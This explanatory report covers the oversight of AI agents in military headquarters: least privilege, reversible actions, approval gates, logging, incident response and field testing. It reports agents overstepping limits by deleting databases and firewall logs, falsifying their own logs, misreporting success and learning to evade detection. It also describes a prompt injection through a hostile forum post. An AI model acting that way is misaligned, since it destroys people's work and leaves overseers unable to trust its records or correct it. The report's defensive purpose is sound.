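Teams of agents are probably most useful when the parts of a job hardly affect each other and a mistake is easy to spot. Searching ten thousand documents for a name is such a job, but planning a river crossing isn't, because each agent's decisions change what the others can assume.

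Several agents can also answer the same question and vote. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if they all run on the same model and read the same outdated report, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will only make people more confident in it. An office that wants a second opinion would do better to give the checking agent a different model and, above all, different sources.

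### Agents from different countries

In a coalition, the agents also work under different national rules. Richard and colleagues imagine an operation in which each country has its own agent system, and a coalition orchestrator merges their answers. The countries differ in their classification rules, their rules of engagement (which set out when their military may use force) and who can approve an action. The national systems send their answers as summaries in ordinary language, so information about these differences has to get through the same kind of handover as the bridge's weight limit.

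Suppose country A's agent advises the coalition to keep off the north road between two and four in the morning. It gives no reason, because the reason is secret. The orchestrator puts the advice in a plan that every partner can read, so country B's staff can guess that A has something planned there, even though A never shared a secret document.

Country B's agent replies that B's aircraft can attack the bridge if one of its officers has confirmed that no civilians are nearby. If the orchestrator shortens this to "B attacks the bridge at 04:00", the plan may break B's rules of engagement. Country C's agent lists a drone as available, although only C's national commander can release it. The orchestrator treats the drone as promised, and the other countries plan around it.

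Liaison officers deal with such problems today. They know which of their country's conditions are firm, and they can call home when unsure. A coalition agent could help them by keeping all the partners' information consistent, which Richard and colleagues expect to improve shared awareness. They also expect the information to become harder to verify, and each country to have more difficulty overseeing what is done with its contribution.

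Richard and colleagues argue that an engineer who connects a new partner's system to a coalition also changes who exchanges information with whom, possibly without any national authority having agreed to it. The coalition's list of tested and approved systems is then out of date. Their example is invented, and they ran no experiment, but the problem would arise in any coalition whose members join or leave during an operation.

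Finding the cause of a mistake would be harder than it is within one country's forces. An investigator might need records from three national systems to learn why the aircraft attacked without a check for civilians. Each country could refuse to release its records because they contain secrets, including those its agent had left out of the summary.

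## Limiting access and making actions reversible

A headquarters can decide what an agent can reach and arrange its systems so that people can undo some of the agent's mistakes, even though it can't make sure the agent always chooses well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives advice on this. When the NSA (2026) announced the guide on 30 April, it encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt the measures.

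### The six-agency guide

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, like the procurement agent.
- Design and configuration: someone sets up the system badly, for example so that it checks permissions only at startup.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. If its goal is to keep a server running, it might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
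- Structure: faults spread through the connections between agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can work out what caused a mistake. If several agents approve a wrong payment together, each one's log may show only a small, reasonable step.

The groups overlap. The guide lists the agent that deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but it would fit equally well under privilege.

Most of the recommended controls come from ordinary computer security. Each agent should have its own identity, as few privileges as possible and no way to change the logs, and other systems should check its requests. The agencies also want organisations to give agents more freedom in stages and take it back after failures.

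The guide's most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The day after it came out, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI products on networks for secret and more highly classified data.

The agencies say that flaws in agents can combine in unpredictable ways, and that the standards and tests for finding them are immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They add that dropping a low-value chore may be safer than giving it to an agent. For example, an office that needs its folder tidied every week could stop saving four versions of every plan.

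In its January memo, the Pentagon worries instead that an opponent will gain an advantage while the US military hesitates. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) partly agrees on network defence. In a July statement about the Hugging Face attack, it called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses.

The guide is also somewhat inconsistent. It notes that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and explains how to approve high-stakes actions, but an organisation that followed its advice would never give such actions to an agent. Perhaps the agencies expected many readers to go further than they recommend. An agent that can only read one folder on a secret network may be low-risk, but its task is still sensitive, so the official who grants its authority to operate is departing from the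 advice and should record why.

### What each control stops

If an agent has its own account, an administrator can shut it off without locking out the officer it works for. The guide recommends a register of approved agents, so that other systems can refuse any agent that isn't listed. The register would help the Pentagon find abandoned agents, though registering more than 100,000 agents would be a lot of work. A separate account doesn't limit the damage an agent can do if an administrator copies all the officer's rights to that account. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026).

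Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, and *Back to the Future*, an August post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If a thief finds a token at a random point in its life, it will keep working for half its lifetime on average. That is six months for a token that lasts a year and seven and a half minutes for one that lasts fifteen minutes. Some systems also tie a token to a key that the agent's program holds, so a copy of the token doesn't work without the key.

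Giving tokens a short lifetime does little to stop an agent that misuses a valid one, because the agent can do damage before the token expires. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A short lifetime also doesn't help if someone steals the key that signs the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises organisations to revoke them separately.

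A permission check at every call prevents an agent from relying on rights that somebody has since withdrawn. It can also deal with the clerk who asks a shared agent about a secret annex. Let A be the set of things the agent may do, U what the user may do, and T what the task requires. The server should allow only what is in all three sets:

allowed = A ∩ U ∩ T

The annex is in A but not in U, so the server refuses to open it. This check works only if the server can identify the clerk as the source of the request. If the request has passed through two subagents, the server may receive only the name of the last one. NIST mentions transaction tokens, a specification meant to carry the original permission along the whole chain and narrow it at each handover.

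Even if each tool call is checked separately, an agent can create a secret by combining files that its user is allowed to open. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how a system could judge the sensitivity of such combined data.

Another control is to list the destinations an agent may contact and block all others. This is stronger than listing forbidden destinations, which leaves the agent able to reach any that nobody thought of. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommended using a list of approved destinations at a conference in December, according to MeriTalk. Such a list would have stopped the agent in the forum-post example from mailing a patrol schedule to an unknown address, but it would not stop an agent from sending a secret annex to an approved unit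 that has no clearance for it. Someone also has to keep the list current.

A sandbox that contains only a copy of the shared folder can protect the real files, because an agent that deletes everything deletes only the copy. But the officer wants the real folder tidied, so someone eventually has to apply the agent's changes to it, and the sandbox can't show whether those changes are right. A sandbox may also have flaws, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered, so staff should test from inside it whether they can reach anything outside it.

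All these limits should be outside the model, in software that the model can't change. A model may delete a plan even if its prompt says "Never delete a plan", but a file server can block the deletion. Barlet warned agencies not to rely on instructions as guardrails. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal suggested a gateway, a program that monitors what goes into and out of an agent and can cut off its access. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the Replit and PocketOS deletions support their argument. A gateway could block a file marked "secret" but might let through secret information that the agent has reworded.

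NIST also warns that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. On military networks with decades of deferred maintenance, closing old accounts might do as much good as adding a new control.

The guide recommends several overlapping controls. If three controls each miss one bad action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one bad action in a thousand gets past all three (0.1³). But if all three rely on the same identity server, an attacker who takes over that server may defeat all three at once.

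### Standards for agents' identities

NIST is still working out how its identity standards should apply to agents. In September, it finished general guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors (2026) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have an identity that people can trace to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. Its permissions should also be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and a practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

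In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says standards are normally much more mature when his organisation begins this kind of project. NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the versions for single agents and for teams of agents as proposals. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September executive order tells US agencies to use for AI.)

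Zero trust is a more established approach, in which a system verifies each request even if it comes from inside the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to align their controls on agents with it, and their reading list includes the NSA's guidelines for implementing it. John Sahlin of the defence contractor GDIT, who spoke at the same event as Barlet, wants agents to receive temporary permissions for specific tasks and no standing access.

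A defence buyer can already ask for some of these measures, such as access tokens that expire quickly and work with only one service, but it will have to decide for itself how to combine them.

### Methods for undoing an action

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state before the change does harm. This depends mostly on the system the agent acts on, since a better model can't bring back a file that the server has erased. Engineers therefore have to build reversibility into that system.

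A snapshot records a folder or disk as it was at one moment. Many storage systems save only the blocks of data that have changed since the last snapshot, which makes hourly snapshots practical. If an agent damages files in a folder at 10:14, a technician can go back to the 10:00 version. But restoring the whole folder at noon would also erase two hours of other people's work, so the technician should restore only the affected files. The agent must not have permission to delete snapshots, or one bad command could remove both the files and the snapshots.

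With staged deletion, the delete command moves a file to a holding area, and a separate program erases it later. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example. The holding period has to be longer than the time between uses of the file. If people open a form once a month and the system erases it after a week, they will discover the deletion too late to restore the file. Staged deletion is also a poor choice for a secret file on an unclassified network, because security staff want it removed immediately.

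In a dry run, the program lists the changes it would make without making them. The officer with the shared folder would see that the agent was about to delete the current plan. If a colleague edits one of the files after the officer reads the list, the program should detect the change and stop.

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent is moving twenty files in a transaction and the connection fails after the twelfth, the system puts the first twelve back. This prevents half-finished work, but it doesn't stop a wrong change that the agent completes. A transaction also rarely covers separate systems, so an agent that has booked a truck in one and fuel in another would have to cancel each booking itself.

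Delayed sending holds a message so that someone can still stop it. If people notice a wrong attachment after m minutes on average, and are equally likely to notice it in any minute, a delay of d minutes catches a share 1 − e^(−d/m) of the mistakes. If the average is an hour, a ten-minute delay catches only about 15% of them, and an hour's delay would catch 63% but make many orders arrive too late. The delay is much more useful if the program shows the sender the attachment immediately.

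### Ten staff actions

The table assumes that a headquarters already uses these methods.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | Yes | Broken links for a while |
| Edit a document | Yes, if the system keeps versions | Decisions based on the wrong text |
| Delete a file | Yes, during the holding period | Time lost looking for it |
| Move a meeting | Mostly | People who missed it |
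| Book a seat on a flight | Partly | Someone else may have lost the seat |
| Order spare parts | Until the supplier ships them | Cost, and a shortage elsewhere |
| Widen access to a folder | The setting, yes | Whatever people read in the meantime |
| Disconnect a server | The connection, yes | The minutes without contact |
| Send a plan to a unit | No, once the delay has passed | A unit acting on the wrong plan |
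| Show a secret to someone without clearance | No | That person knows it |

Software can restore only what it controls, so it can't undo what a reader has learned. If an agent sends someone the wrong plan, a correction can replace it, but no correction can make a reader forget a secret. The secret's owner can sometimes make it useless by changing a password or moving the time of an attack, but that won't work for an informant's name. Nearly all the protection for messages and secrets therefore has to come before the agent acts.

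### Redesigning the shared-folder assistant

The officer's assistant originally ran under her account. In the redesign, it has its own account with rights for one task. The folder still holds forty files, but the other numbers are invented.

| What it can reach | With the officer's rights | With rights for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | 60,000 on the shared drive | 40 in the planning folder |
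| Files to change | Any that she may edit | It may rename or move the 40, but not edit their text |
| Deletion | Any file that she may delete, immediately | It may put the 40 in a holding area for 60 days |
| Messages | Any address, immediately | The three units, after a ten-minute delay |
| Other systems | Personnel and supply databases | None |
| Credential | Works as long as she is logged in | Expires after 15 minutes |
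| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks | Empty at the start |

The task now runs like this:

1. The officer chooses the folder and the three units in a form. A server issues a token with those limits.
2. The agent reads the folder and returns a dry-run list of changes.
3. When she accepts the list, the file server takes a snapshot and makes the changes as one transaction.
4. The agent picks the file to send. An ordinary mail program checks its classification marking against each unit's clearance, then holds the message for ten minutes and shows her the attachment.

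The officer sets the limits before the agent reads anything, so text hidden in a file can't add a fourth recipient. The number of files the agent could permanently destroy falls from as many as 60,000 to zero.

The agent can still mistake last month's plan for the current one, and if the officer doesn't look at the attachment in time, the units will get the wrong plan again. It would be better if the plan's owner marked one file as current and the mail program blocked any other version. The choice would then not depend on when someone last saved a file, but if the owner forgets to update the mark, the program will allow only the old plan.

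### What the limits cost

Permission checks take little time. If each one takes a twentieth of a second, a task with 300 tool calls lasts 15 seconds longer. Missing permissions cause longer delays. If a headquarters runs 200 agent tasks a day and 5% of them need something outside their limits, ten tasks a day will have to wait for access. At twenty minutes per request, the delays total more than three hours a day.

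Booth and colleagues asked how to set the minimum privileges for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. A headquarters could let the agent draft actions for a few weeks without carrying them out, and record which permissions it would have used. But those weeks probably won't include an emergency in which the agent needs a file it doesn't normally use.

People will get around limits that are too annoying. NIST reports that giving agents one's own credentials has quickly become common, and argues that secure methods have to be easy for consumers to use. The same is probably true for tired watch officers. Setting up and maintaining narrow permissions also takes staff, and Rojas told the October conference that cutbacks already make it hard to keep a person involved at every step.

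Units at the front may lose contact with the server that checks permissions. If an agent's access token expires after fifteen minutes, the agent can work for at most that long during a twelve-hour outage. A twelve-hour token would keep it running, but an enemy who captured the computer could use the agent's access until the token expired, and headquarters couldn't revoke it.

The six agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, but also that agents keep some functions when others fail. One way to do both is to place a small permission server with the unit. It could let the agent read maps and supply lists for a day without contact, while permission to delete files or change accounts would still expire after fifteen minutes. In October, Judson Walker of Versa Networks similarly called for controlling security rules centrally and enforcing them close to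 the systems they protect, including distant devices.

When a unit loses its link, each message its agent queues should have an expiry time, after which the system prompts someone in the unit to decide whether to send it. Otherwise, a fuel request queued at 02:00 could go out when the link returns at 14:00, and if the battalion has moved by then, the trucks could drive to an empty position.

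## Human approval, records and response to incidents

An AI agent may write a fuel request for a battalion that then moves before a tired sergeant reviews the request twelve hours later. If the screen shows only "Send message?", he will probably press Yes. He can see that the destination is wrong if the screen also shows where the battalion was when the agent wrote the request and where it is now.

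### What a person needs to approve an action

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a person's permission. It works only if that person knows what the action will do, has the authority to allow it, has time to check it and can realistically refuse. Richard and colleagues draw a similar list from research on supervision, and add that the person needs a good idea of what the system will probably do next and where it tends to fail.

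If an agent asks an officer for permission to send a plan to three units, the screen should show her the first page and the names of the recipients, because a file with the right name may contain last month's plan. She may have authority to send the plan but not to release a secret annex that belongs to another section. The approval gate should pass the request to release the annex to someone who has that authority.

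Refusing also has to be practical. If the agent is the only way to reach the units before the deadline, they get nothing if the officer refuses. She is much freer to say no if she can attach the right file and send it herself.

The approval gate also needs a rule for what happens if the officer doesn't respond. Letting the agent proceed would mean that nobody reviews its actions while she is asleep, but treating her silence as a refusal could leave a unit without fuel.

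### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

| Form of control | In the folder task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The officer answers about fifty requests | She may pay little attention to the last forty |
| Approving a plan | She accepts one list of moves, deletions and messages | The agent may meet something that the list didn't foresee |
| Watching, with power to stop | She follows a running log and can press a stop button | The agent may do the damage before she reacts |

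Approving a plan can save a lot of time, but only if software restricts the agent to the exact actions listed in the plan. A plan as vague as "tidy the folder and inform the units" would permit almost anything.

Human monitoring of an agent suits slow work and actions that people can undo. If the agent makes a tool call every two seconds and the officer needs thirty seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will make another fifteen calls in that time.

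### The workload of checking everything

In April, staff used agents on GenAI.mil about 180,000 times a week, or roughly 25,000 times a day. Most of those agents only draft text. As an illustration, suppose that they could act, that each session involved ten commands, and that a person spent ten seconds checking each one:

25,000 × 10 × 10 seconds = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 694 hours a day

That is a full working day for about 87 people. Ten commands per request is plausible. Lebanon24, relaying an article that the security company BeyondTrust sponsored on BleepingComputer, reports that over four weeks programming agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, or just under ten per request.

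At ten seconds per check, the ten checks in each of the 25,000 daily sessions take only 100 seconds. Ten seconds is enough time to read a command but too little to open a plan and see whether it is current. If a proper check takes two minutes, each session needs twenty minutes of checking, and the daily total rises to more than 8,300 hours. Many people would then be quicker doing the job by hand.

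### Over-reliance and the rubber stamp

People also tend to check less carefully as a system becomes more reliable. Richard and colleagues, citing Onnasch and colleagues (2014) among others, write that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. In studies of people who supervise remote systems or several systems at once, the time available to step in is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and it often matters more than experience.

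Asking the agent to explain itself may not prevent over-reliance. Explanations help with some tasks, but research, including Romeo and Conti (2026), suggests that they can make over-reliance worse, especially if they are hard to follow or merely make an answer sound plausible.

There is less evidence about agents that act on computers. Richard and colleagues cite Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) and Huq and colleagues (2026), whose work on software and web agents suggests that users check selectively and rely on rules of thumb, because they can't inspect everything an agent does as it happens. This is sensible if they choose the right actions to check. Much of the older research concerns vehicles, robots and other machines, so it is a less certain guide to how an officer would treat an agent's request to delete a file.

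Richard and colleagues give an invented example of approval becoming a formality. A headquarters system recommends reassigning tasks whenever a unit's status changes, and officers approve its recommendations. The system produces these regardless of how many officers are on duty, so officers have the least time for each decision when the fighting is heaviest. If a proper review takes one minute, an officer can keep up with 40 recommendations an hour. At 180 an hour, she must either cut each review to twenty seconds or fall behind by 120 recommendations every hour.

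Once officers approve almost everything the system recommends, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues therefore want military commands to record how often people reject its recommendations, and why.

The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because it rises both when the system improves and when people stop checking. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who catches every error approves 99% and one who never checks approves 100%, a difference of about two rejections in 200 recommendations. A command could learn more by inserting a few recommendations it knows are wrong, counting how many the officer catches, and blocking any the officer approves. It should do this in exercises, to avoid adding false recommendations during a battle.

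### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents at a conference on 21 October 2026, according to MeriTalk. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the human has "always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have the staff for this. He would let AI agents do the work "and then report back to us", with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

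Both men work for civilian agencies, but a military headquarters faces the same choice. If keeping people in the loop means having them approve every command, the workload figures support Rojas. Phogat's position is easier to defend if it also lets people approve plans, or watch the agents and stop them if necessary. Rojas's arrangement also has a weakness, because agents often report success when they have failed.

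One compromise is to require approval only for actions that people can't undo or that could do serious harm. In Anthropic's study of its customers, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, 250,000 commands a day would require 2,000 approvals. At two minutes each, these would take about 67 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to check every command hurriedly.

The PocketOS case is a good argument for such approval gates. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a claim by PocketOS's chief executive that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. A gate could have prevented the loss if the person asked to approve the deletion had known that the volume also held the backups.

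The compromise depends on how well software recognises the actions it should hold. Suppose it misses 5% of the 2,000 irreversible actions and wrongly holds 2% of the other 248,000. Each day, 100 irreversible actions would go ahead without approval, and people would receive 6,860 requests, about 72% of them unnecessary. They would soon get used to pressing Yes. Simple fixed rules may work better than a model's judgement. For example, the software could hold every message that leaves the section and every change to an account's rights.

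Harm can also build up from steps that are easy to undo one at a time. An officer can correct a wrong grid reference in seconds, but the correction comes too late if a convoy has already driven there. Approval rules should therefore account for who will act on a result and how soon. Selective approval seems clearly better than asking people to approve everything, provided it is combined with these rules, narrow permissions and random checks of the actions that don't need approval.

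### Records that separate the user from the agent

The 10:14 deletion of the current plan, logged under the officer's name while she was in a meeting, would be easier to explain if investigators had these records:

| Record | Where it comes from | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Identity server | Which computer was using her account |
| Request | Program that runs the agent | What she asked for, in her own words |
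| Tool call | Program that runs the agent | What the agent tried to do, and what it had just read |
| Approval | Approval gate | Who allowed the action, and what the screen showed |
| Deletion | File server | Whether the file really disappeared, and when |

When a file is deleted from an agent's account, investigators can compare the officer's request, the agent's tool calls and the file server's log to find out who chose to delete it. If the officer wrote "delete the 3 March plan", the decision was hers. If she wrote "tidy the folder" and the agent then named that file in a tool call, the agent chose it. If the server logged a deletion but no tool call matches it, somebody probably used the account directly. To make these comparisons, investigators need the same request number on every tool call that follows from a request, including those by subagents.

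The record should also include blocked attempts. An agent that sends a plan to an approved address may have tried three forbidden addresses first, and a log of only successful actions would not show those attempts.

An agent that can write to its own log can add false entries, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case, or delete the log while clearing space on a disk. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive advises organisations to rely on the log kept by the system that receives the agent's requests and to treat the agent's account as an unverified claim. The officer shouldn't be able to change the log either, or she could delete a file herself and blame the agent.

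Staff also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. The same executive writes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. An office that erases its logs after thirty days would have had no record of either incident left to examine. Long storage creates a security problem on a secret network, because the log of an agent that reads secret files contains secrets, and the headquarters can't simply send it to the software's supplier.

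### The October 2026 incident guide

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary guide called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to restrict their task or keep them under human oversight. Its examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

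The ten practices cover preparation (1 and 2), detection (3 and 4), response (5 and 6), recovery (7) and reporting (8 to 10):

1. Give agents minimal access, allow only listed network destinations, and expect agents to find any misconfiguration.
2. Prepare staff with drills and outside audits, and start a run only if leaders accept the assessed risk.
3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network for unexpected activity.
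4. Test the monitors, and keep agents from interfering with them.
5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Shut down unwanted activity and limit its effects.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting.
8. Coordinate with everyone affected, including organisations that were not the final target.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public where appropriate.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' guide recommends canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. These would be easy for a headquarters to adopt. For example, an administrator could put a fake fuel plan in a folder outside the agent's scope and set an alarm to go off if anything opens the file.

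The guide does not count an action as a control incident if an operator or an adversary directed it. If a hostile forum post gets an agent to send out a patrol schedule, the leak is not a control incident, but it would be if the agent sent the schedule on its own initiative. The BleepingComputer article objects that this rule is hard to apply, because investigators rarely know at first why an agent acted. They do know which credentials it used and what it did with them.

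The distinction is still useful because, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, different causes may need different investigations. A hostile post leads investigators to an attacker, whereas an agent that oversteps unprompted may need new limits or retraining. A headquarters can classify the incident after it has contained the agent.

A mistake that breaks no limit may also fall outside the definition. For example, an agent with permission to delete old plans might misjudge a date and delete the current one. The units would still lose their plan. NIST may fill this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering a separate part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

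The guide is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. A military cyber unit may well have such agents, but an office that uses GenAI.mil probably doesn't. The Mitiga executive complains that the guide neglects the organisations that agents have harmed, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. The complaint is only partly fair. The eighth practice tells developers to notify victims, though it gives victims little help in detecting the damage themselves.

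### Responding to one faulty agent

Suppose an agent manages a brigade's trucks and ferry bookings. At 02:20 a duty sergeant notices that it has cancelled another unit's ferry bookings for two ambulances to make room for fuel trucks. Nobody had authorized it to change that unit's bookings. Eleven trucks are on the road, and their drivers rely on the agent for route changes.

The sergeant first has to stop the agent from making more changes. Typing "stop" may not be enough, because the agent can keep acting while its tools still work. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which staff order an agent to stop and then check that it has lost access and stopped acting. Staff should run the drill before the agent gets access to real systems, and should test agents together if they will work as a team. ExecutiveGov's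 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that uses several connected services. In this case, a subagent on another server might still be cancelling bookings.

Next, an administrator revokes every credential the agent could use, including keys for outside services, which are easy to miss. In October, OpenCode told some users that keys they had stored with it for other companies' AI services had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and the account's owner may not know that the key has leaked.

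Staff then preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or rebuilds anything. The guide lists the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its working environment, the logs and the rejected tool calls. A brigade that rents a commercial model can't copy the weights, so it should record the exact version and ask the supplier to keep it. The original record matters because an agent may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce the incident. The guide recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

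To restore the service, staff first give the ambulances their places back and then turn to the agent. According to National Law Review, the guide calls for rebuilding the agent from verified copies and checking that the monitors, logs, permission limits and stop controls work. Staff can also replay the incident to see whether the new limits would have caught it. Whoever approves the restart should record the remaining risk.

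When Army Cyber Command retrains an agent after a mistake, it has to avoid making the problem harder to see. An agent that is penalized only when somebody catches its mistakes may learn to avoid being caught. The guide warns about this for incidents during training, but the risk also applies to the command's retraining.

The medical unit should get a phone call at 02:21, long before the investigation ends. Eurasia Review suggests that a later report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If the sergeant had caught the cancellations before they went through, a near-miss report with the same details would still help other units. Parts of either report may be secret, so the brigade may need a separate version for the developer.

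### When stopping an agent does harm

If a sergeant stops an agent that is directing eleven trucks, the trucks still need directions. Suppose the agent was making 60 route changes an hour, one of them wrong, and the two soldiers who take over can make 20 an hour each. Stopping it would prevent one wrong change an hour but leave 20 others undone. This could be the right choice if the missed changes only cause delays and the wrong one could send an ambulance away from the wounded. If drivers need the changes to avoid a minefield, the sergeant might do better to block the agent's access to bookings and let it keep suggesting routes for a person to confirm.

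A stop button should therefore let the sergeant block one tool, freeze new actions or, if neither is enough, shut everything down. The software should also list unfinished work, such as trucks under way and unconfirmed bookings, so he can see what he has interrupted.

Japan's AI safety institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. The American guide's advice to pause similar agents could have this effect. Thousands of agents on GenAI.mil may use the same model, and pausing them all because one mishandled ferry bookings would disrupt much harmless work. Starting with agents that have the same tools and permissions would make more sense.

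Waiting for a person to decide can also be dangerous. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Automatic stops would help, but an opponent who learned what triggers them could provoke one just before an attack. The brigade could reduce the damage from any stop by regularly running a convoy without the agent, so that the soldiers on duty know how to direct eleven trucks by radio.

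## Testing agents and deciding to field them

A brigade that can direct its trucks by radio has to decide whether to let an agent do it instead. The official who signs the agent's authority to operate (ATO) may have good test results from a training area in spring, and has to judge from them how the agent will behave in winter, on another network, with real ambulances waiting for a ferry.

### The assurance case

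Engineers use an assurance case to set out their judgement of whether a system is acceptable. It has three parts. The claims are the conditions the system must meet to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why the test results should also hold when the system is in use.

Suppose the claim is that the folder agent will send the three units the current plan. The evidence is that testers built 200 practice folders and the agent picked the right plan every time. The argument linking the two is that the practice folders resemble real ones. If nobody reopened the practice plans after writing them, the newest plan always had the latest save date. An agent that mistakes the save date for the date a plan was written would pass all 200 tests, then fail in the first real folder where a colleague had opened and saved an old plan after the current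 one was written.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument that an agent will behave in the field as it did in testing to be the weakest part of the case for fielding it. A test programme can meet every procedural requirement and still give an official no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

### What 240 test practices take for granted

To find where the argument fails, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing military AI, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 practices and worked out what each assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

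The researchers then compared these eight assumptions, which they sort into four clusters, with seven properties of agents. An agent may keep memories between tasks, shift its priorities without an instruction, gain tools after its approval, take actions that nobody listed in advance, and choose its own sources. Its runs can also diverge as each step builds on the last, and it can hand work to other agents. The researchers say these properties weaken all eight assumptions.

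Three of the assumptions concern specifiability, which is whether testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance. Nobody can test everything, so testers divide cases into groups and try one from each. In an invented example, a system proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" might try only the harmless maintenance move and miss the dangerous one.

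Stability also covers the assumptions that repeated trials are comparable, that old results stay valid and that the system's objective stays the same. Suppose an agent that coordinates several levels of command moves fuel deliveries ahead of repairs. It may have done so because it received new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent. The new priority list looks the same in both cases, and the units below receive new tasks before anyone finds out why the priorities changed.

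Composability is the assumption that tests of the parts indicate how the whole system will perform. It fails in the river-crossing example, where three answers were valid but the plan had no usable bridge. Richard and colleagues also cite research in which the choice of software framework affected a team's performance about as much as the choice of model. If a headquarters keeps its tested model but replaces the orchestrator, much of its test evidence may therefore no longer apply.

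The last cluster, supervisability, contains only the assumption that a person can act as a control on the system. The researchers don't assess whether better tests could make this assumption safe to rely on, because that would take experiments with human operators. Testers would also have to measure how well the system performs before anyone could judge whether an officer trusts it too much.

### Ten narrower claims

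The researchers conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims for the other three clusters. The examples in the table apply these claims to the folder agent and to a team of similar agents.

| Claim | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent works for planning folders of up to 100 files, and staff use it for nothing else |
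| Correct path | Testers can recognise a bad step even if the final folder looks right |
| Enforced rules | Software checks every deletion before it happens |
| Discrimination | Staff can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation |
| Diagnosis | They can trace the change to a note, a tool or an update, and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | When a commander withdraws a plan, it also disappears from the agent's notes and summaries in time |
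| Composition | Tests of the whole team show how it differs from its parts |
| Interfaces | Testers can read and vary the messages between agents |
| Attribution and propagation | They can find where an error began and how it spread |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team |

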